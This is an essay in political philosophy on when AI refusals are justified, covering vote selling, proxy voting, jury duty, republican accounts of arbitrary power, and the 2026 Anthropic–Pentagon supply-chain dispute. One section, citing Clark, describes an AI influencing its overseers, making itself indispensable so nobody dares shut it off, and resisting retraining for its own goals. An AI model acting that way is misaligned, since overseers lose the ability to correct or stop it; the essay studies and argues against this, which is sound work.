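Bans on selling votes also restrict willing adults. Suppose Ana would beat Ben by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If a property developer pays 201 of Ana's supporters $50 each to switch, Ben wins by two votes, and the developer has decided who governs the city for $10,050. Each seller has made a sensible bargain, because her own vote would almost certainly not have changed the result. But together the sales harm all 10,000 voters and everyone else in the city. A ban therefore protects people outside the bargain, although it might also have the paternalistic aim of protecting poor people from selling something they would later miss.

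John Stuart Mill gave a different reason in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He held that a voter has her vote in trust for the public. He argued that if it belonged to her for her own sake, no one could blame her for selling it. His view suggests that she may not do whatever she likes with her vote, even when she takes no money for it. But a trustee may take advice and even employ an agent, so his view does not settle whether she may use an AI assistant. Mill himself concluded that people should usually vote in public, so that their neighbours could see how they used the trust, but most democracies have rejected that conclusion.

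Secrecy makes the ban on selling votes easier to enforce, because a buyer cannot check how the seller voted. An assistant that votes by itself would give him a way to check. He could pay a voter to let him write her assistant's instructions, then confirm that she had not changed them. The voter in the ballot case is not selling her vote, but people who want to sell theirs could use a service built for her.

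Proxy voting is the voter's best precedent. Britain lets a voter who will be away, or who has a disability, appoint someone else to vote for her. She can tell her proxy which candidate to choose, but nobody checks that he does so, and she may never find out. France lets voters appoint a proxy without giving a reason. If some democracies let a voter hand her vote to her brother with no guarantee that she will learn how he used it, a company that refuses her needs to explain what makes an assistant different.

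The limits on proxies suggest an answer. In Britain, one person may act as proxy for at most four voters, no more than two of whom may be living in the country. France normally allows one person to hold only one proxy from a voter in France. These limits stop anybody from collecting many votes. If 60,000 British residents wanted proxies, they would need at least 30,000 people to act for them, and those people would disagree about politics, whereas one model could fill in all 60,000 ballots. A proxy must also be a person entitled to vote, and is therefore a fellow citizen who will live with the result.

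These rules allow a single delegation but treat the accumulation of many as dangerous. A law on AI assistants that copied them might permit the arrangement in the ballot case for a few voters with good reasons, but would rule out the many-voters case. Such a law would also be hard to apply to software. If every voter's assistant runs as a separate copy, each copy holds only one proxy, but the copies may all be biased in the same direction. A sensible limit would have to apply to the model or the company behind it.

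### Duties to a defendant

Jury service is the clearest example of a civic duty that people owe to others. In England, a person who ignores a summons without a good reason risks a fine of up to £1,000. She can ask to postpone her service or to be excused, but she may not send a substitute, even a more capable one. The state summons her because defendants need juries, rather than for her own benefit. If everyone could decline, juries would consist of people with time to spare or a desire to punish.

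Supporters of compulsory voting often compare it to jury duty, but a court summons only a few people at a time, and they decide what happens to one identifiable person. A juror who lets an assistant choose her verdict wrongs a defendant who is entitled to the judgment of people who heard the evidence. An AI system therefore has a strong reason to refuse her. This reason is not paternalistic, and it applies even to a single request, whatever other jurors do. A voter who delegates her ballot wrongs no particular person in this way.

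An AI system could still help the juror without deciding for her, for example by explaining what "beyond reasonable doubt" means, much as an interpreter helps a deaf juror follow the proceedings. Courts generally have to approve such help, because either side may want to challenge it.

### How far the analogy goes

The ballot case resembles each of these laws in some way. Like a worker who wants to show her ballot, the voter may expose other people to pressure. She may also, like someone who sells her vote, make a bargain that suits her but harms the city if others copy it. But legislatures made these laws, and voters can elect representatives who will repeal them. Australian voters have shown little wish to repeal compulsory voting. The Parliament of Australia's *A century of compulsory voting and the character of Australian democracy* reports that public support for it has stayed at around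 70 percent for more than half a century.

The laws also come with exemptions and procedures. An Australian who seems not to have voted receives a notice and can reply that she did vote, or that she had a good reason not to. If the official rejects her reason, she can have a court decide. The courts have published their reasoning in such cases since the 1920s, so she can find out beforehand whether her excuse is likely to work. When an AI assistant refuses a voter's request, the company may not have published its rule, the model may apply it inconsistently, and she may have nobody to complain to. Adopting the constraints that bind Australian officials would make companies' rules less arbitrary, though it would not settle whether companies may make such rules at all.

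Existing law can also weaken the case for refusing. If the law forbids filling in another person's ballot, an assistant can decline simply because it will not help break the law, without relying on a theory of self-government. If a legislature has debated delegation and chosen to allow it, a company that refuses is setting aside the decision of a body with a better claim to speak for the public. The analogy helps the company most where the law does not address the question because legislators have not yet thought about AI.

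In other respects a refusal needs less justification than these laws do. An assistant that refuses doesn't fine or jail anyone. An Australian who hates every candidate must still collect a ballot paper, whereas the voter in the ballot case can vote, stay at home or try another assistant. If she does vote, she can do it without much thought, by copying a friend's choices or numbering the candidates from top to bottom, as some Australians do. Because of the refusal, she loses a few minutes and doesn't get to remain ignorant in the way she asked to.

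A voter who is blind or cannot read may be unable to vote without help. A blanket refusal to help would be harsher on her than the Australian law, which provides for assistance. A company that takes these laws as its model should have its assistant read the ballot to her and mark it as she directs.

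## Is the refusal itself an exercise of arbitrary power?

An AI system that refuses to draft the mayor's rule helps keep the residents free from a power they could not control. But someone decides what the system will refuse, and the mayor and the residents may have no control over that decision either. Republicans who object to the budget machine must therefore apply the same test to the system that refuses to help build it.

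### Who decides what an AI refuses

In one sense the model decides, because no employee reads the mayor's request before the model answers it. But the developer usually has more lasting power, because it trained the model and can train a replacement. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of its prompts, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to change that. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with the government and other firms to make the model usable for the agency's work.

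If a government can direct the developer, it holds the power to decide what the model refuses. In February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the country's defence, to make the company provide Claude without its usual restrictions. If officials can easily do this, a developer's refusals may protect citizens from mayors and companies but not from the national government. Officials could also use the same power to make models refuse their opponents.

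### A company's rule under the two accounts

Suppose a company publishes a rule that its assistant will not draft laws putting an AI's decisions beyond all review. It tests the assistant, publishes the results, and promises six months' notice before changing the rule. On Lovett's procedural account, the company's power over the mayor is then much less arbitrary than if the assistant judged each request individually. But Lovett requires the rules to be effective, so a court or regulator would have to be able to enforce them. Otherwise the company could break its promise whenever it liked, and the published rule would show only what the company currently wants.

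Even an enforceable rule fails Pettit's democratic test if users and citizens have no control over its content. Like the weaker groups in Lovett's example, they can hold the powerful to a rule but cannot change it. A user who switches to another assistant escapes the rule without changing it. The residents may not be using the assistant, in which case they cannot escape the rule by switching.

The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an elected council votes on each disputed request without following any settled principle. The residents have some control over the council, but nobody can predict its decisions. Lovett would object, while Pettit might accept the arrangement if the residents could effectively challenge the results.

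Democratic control does not entitle the mayor to cancel the rule for himself. If anyone could exempt himself, a rule against seizing power would restrain nobody who wanted power. Pettit asks that everyone subject to a power share equally in controlling it, so the mayor is entitled to the same share as any other resident. The ballot case is different, because the company could make refusal a default setting that the voter can switch off. She would then control the refusal, much as Andrea controls what Bob does with her key, but it would no longer stop her from handing over her vote.

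| Who decides, and how | Procedural account | Democratic account |
|---|---|---|
| The model, case by case | Arbitrary, unless its judgments reliably follow a rule that people know | Arbitrary |
| The developer, under a published rule it can change at will | Partly arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| The developer, under a published rule that a court or regulator enforces | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary, if the public cannot change the rule |
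| Officials who direct the developer in private | Arbitrary | Arbitrary, even if voters elected them, because voters cannot contest what they cannot see |
| A legislature, through a public law that courts apply | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary, if citizens share control of the legislature equally |

### Three kind masters

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that no group of people can be a guardian strong enough to restrain the government but too weak to threaten anybody else. On Pettit's theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and the citizens protect themselves from the state by being ready to vote, protest and, as a last resort, rebel. Simpson objects that a people strong enough to do this can also dominate any one of its members.

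Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them can interfere with the slave together, but none can do so alone. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of each kind master. If all three are kind, Simpson thinks they dominate the slave jointly, because he still has reason to ingratiate himself with them and only their kindness protects him.

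In Simpson's more realistic example, a Dalit, a member of a group that other Hindus traditionally treated as untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He could fight off one attacker but not two. Even if all the villagers sincerely reject caste, only their convictions stop them from attacking him, and Pettit denies that a master's good convictions make a slave free.

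Pettit could reply that nobody dominates the slave if no single master could harm him just by deciding to. Simpson answers that by this standard the people have no power over the state, because no single citizen can overthrow it. He thinks they do have that power, just as people on a beach have the power to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, even before they link arms. If groups can hold power jointly, a group can always dominate an individual, and if they can't, nothing stops the state from dominating everyone. Pettit later answered Kolodny that a group which might form is not yet an agent with power, and that answer also applies here. But Simpson had anticipated a similar reply, and pointed out that a team can form easily once somebody proposes a plan.

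An AI guardian makes this problem worse. Suppose three companies supply the AI systems that run a country's ministries, and any two of them could bring the government to a halt by refusing to work for it. Two companies could use this power to stop a president from cancelling an election, but also to stop an elected president from carrying out a popular programme or to deny a critic the public services she relies on. Only their two boards of directors would have to agree, and they could do so quickly. A people can resist its government only if a great many citizens agree to act, and they are unlikely to agree on persecuting one neighbour.

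Governments have always relied on soldiers and clerks, each of whom could refuse an order, and this gave citizens some protection. If a government replaces 10,000 clerks with copies of a model that never refuses, that protection disappears. A model that sometimes refuses restores part of it, but one company then makes the decision that 10,000 people used to make separately.

Republicans can reply that institutions can disperse and check this power. Many developers could write different rules, competition law could stop them from coordinating, and courts could order a company to provide services it had promised. Guardians that can only refuse cannot tax or arrest anyone. Simpson would say that joint action remains possible, and that Pettit cannot dismiss it as unlikely. But Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, depending on how much of someone's life a power covers, how easily its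 holders can use it, and how important the affected choices are. Dispersal makes the power harder to use, and limiting guardians to refusal narrows what it covers. The reply therefore supports having many weak guardians but does little to defend a single strong one.

Simpson also asks whether something without a will, such as a wall, could protect people without making them depend on its permission. Social norms fail this test because people have to enforce them, but he adds that machines might one day pass it. A model that mechanically applied a fixed rule would come close, but its developer could still replace it, so people would depend on whoever controlled the next version. Simpson concludes that freedom always rests partly on other people's civic virtue. If he is right, no set of rules for AI systems can remove the need for restraint among the people who build and direct them.

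### A veto that exists only on paper

A very capable model might also weaken its developer's control over it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a benevolent goal would not prevent this. An AI that treats its goal as settled has a reason to make human intervention less likely, because people might change the goal. An AI whose goal is human welfare would defeat that goal by destroying humanity, but it could still influence its overseers or make itself so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. In the extreme case, people would keep a formal right to overrule the AI but could never exercise it.

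An AI's concern for everyone's welfare does little to prevent this, because only a few people hold the veto. Suppose 100 overseers control an AI that serves a million people, all equally well off. Even if the overseers lost all their welfare when the AI gained control of them, total welfare would fall by only one part in 10,000. On Clark's assumptions, that loss would deter the AI only if controlling the overseers advanced its goal by no more than the same fraction. The argument does not apply to an AI that is uncertain about its goal in the right way, or to one that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes. Clark also accepts that people disagree about how common AI systems with settled goals are.

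For a republican, people whose veto never works are dominated, however well the AI treats them. Even a model trained to protect self-government could dominate people in this way. It might seem safer than a model trained to promote welfare, since neutralising people's veto would damage what it was supposed to protect, but it might decide that its developer does not speak for the people and resist retraining for their sake. It would then be a guardian that nobody could correct. To avoid this, a developer needs a model that can decline requests but does not resist when authorised people change it or switch it off.

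### Guardians and vigilantes

A vigilante punishes people he considers guilty, without public authority. Even if he never makes a mistake, he has taken over work that belongs to the police and courts, and the people he punishes cannot appeal. Locke thought that people give up their private right to punish when they form a political society. A critic could say that an AI company that appoints itself guardian of a city's constitution acts like a vigilante, because nobody elected it and it gives the mayor no hearing.

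A defender can reply that declining to take part in something is different from enforcing a rule against it. A printer needs no public authority to refuse to print forged ballot papers, but she would become a vigilante if she broke into a rival's shop and smashed the printing plates. Likewise, an assistant that tells the mayor it won't write his rule has not punished him or stopped him from proposing it.

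This defence is weaker if all the companies agree to turn the mayor away, because together they might decide whether the city can have his rule. It fails if a company also cuts off his other services until he drops the plan. It also fits the many-voters case badly, because there the company refuses in the hope that enough people will start paying attention to politics again. The company cannot justify the policy by its effect on a whole city and also claim that it is only keeping out of something it dislikes. An honest defence would admit that the policy tries to govern people's behaviour and explain why the company may do that.

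### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of wanting to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage terms for the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

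Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limit on surveillance is closer to a protective refusal than the limit on autonomous warfare, because a government that can watch everyone can find and intimidate its opponents. Both limits were contract terms. As Lin notes, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model. The dispute is therefore more about a developer's power over its customer than about a model's refusal of a request.

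At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

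The department's main security argument was about Anthropic's influence over its own models. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". This resembles the republican complaint about a kindly master, because even if Anthropic never interfered, the department would depend on its continued willingness not to.

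Two federal courts reviewed designations that the department had made under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand.

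On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read a broader 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions for ever.

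The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagreed more directly about free speech, because the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin also required a hearing before the penalty, while the majority thought the need for speed justified holding one afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

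On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

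Each side accuses the other of having uncontrolled power, and on the republican test both have a point. Anthropic's limits do fairly well on the procedural account because both sides knew them in advance. Michael later said that company leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the department telephoned for permission. That would have made the limits more flexible but more arbitrary, since whoever answered the call would have decided. The limits fail on the democratic account because no public body had approved them, and Hegseth could fairly say that Americans had elected the president and not Anthropic's executives.

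But the government's power over Anthropic was much greater than Anthropic's power over the government. The department could buy from other companies, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move away from Claude. Anthropic could not find another national government, and Hegseth's order threatened its business with private companies too. A department also has no claim to the independence that republicans want for citizens, because a free people needs its government to depend on others' consent. However, that consent should come from the public rather than from Anthropic.

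Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, makes a distinction relevant to the vigilante objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying an essential system while reserving control over lawful uses of it. This distinction is reasonable when a supplier can change its terms during an operation, but less convincing when the terms are fixed beforehand, because the customer can then decide whether to rely on the product at all.

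### What each safeguard would cure

Publishing the rules makes refusals predictable. If the mayor can read the rule before he starts work, he can hire a lawyer at the outset, and residents can object if they think the rule is too broad or too weak. A notice period also protects people who already rely on the assistant. But publishing a rule does not make it fair or stop the company from replacing it with a worse one.

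Giving reasons makes it harder to use a good rule as a pretext. Lin could test the government's case against Anthropic because the department had to put its reasons on record, and she found nothing in that record about which less drastic measures it had considered. A company that refuses the mayor could likewise say which clause it objects to and what change would satisfy it. The company should take responsibility for this explanation rather than leave it entirely to the model, since a model's stated reason may not be what caused it to refuse.

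An appeal corrects mistakes in particular cases. The health agency got its problem fixed because Anthropic was willing to listen to a government customer, but an ordinary user may never reach anyone who can change a decision. Appeals also have to be quick, because a blind voter whose assistant wrongly refuses to mark her ballot gains nothing from an apology after the election. If the company hears every appeal itself, she still depends on its goodwill, so someone independent should be able to overrule the company.

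Alternative providers reduce dependence on any one company, but they make both justified and mistaken refusals easier to evade. Henderson's warning shows another way they can fail. If a government can penalise each supplier that keeps a limit, every remaining supplier may drop it, leaving officials with many products that won't refuse them. Alternatives therefore help protect self-government only if companies can keep different rules without fear of retaliation.

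Outside review is meant to catch hidden departures from the published rule. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision before the department uses it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why this was inadequate. The appeals judges were less reassured, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". If a hidden restriction affects one prompt in 100,000, reviewers who test 10,000 random prompts have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it. They can improve their chances by examining the training process and testing the most sensitive requests, but they cannot prove that a model has no hidden limits. Even if they find that the company has followed its rule perfectly, their review does not give the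 public control over that rule.

Only democratic authorisation cures that last defect. A legislature could decide which requests AI systems must refuse, may refuse, or must help with. Congress could settle the dispute over surveillance by saying what the military may do with AI, instead of leaving that to a contract between a department and a company. The decision would then belong to people whom voters can remove, and courts could apply it to both companies and officials.

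But a government can also ban refusals that protect people from it. If the law required AI companies to help public officials with every lawful request, an assistant would have to draft the mayor's rule, because proposing a change to a city's charter is usually lawful. A better law would set general limits in advance and prevent the officials they restrain from waiving them. That still requires a legislature that answers to the public. In a country without free elections, the ruler cannot authorise or forbid refusals on the people's behalf, and the democratic test counts against his power far more than it counts against the power of a company that refuses to serve him.
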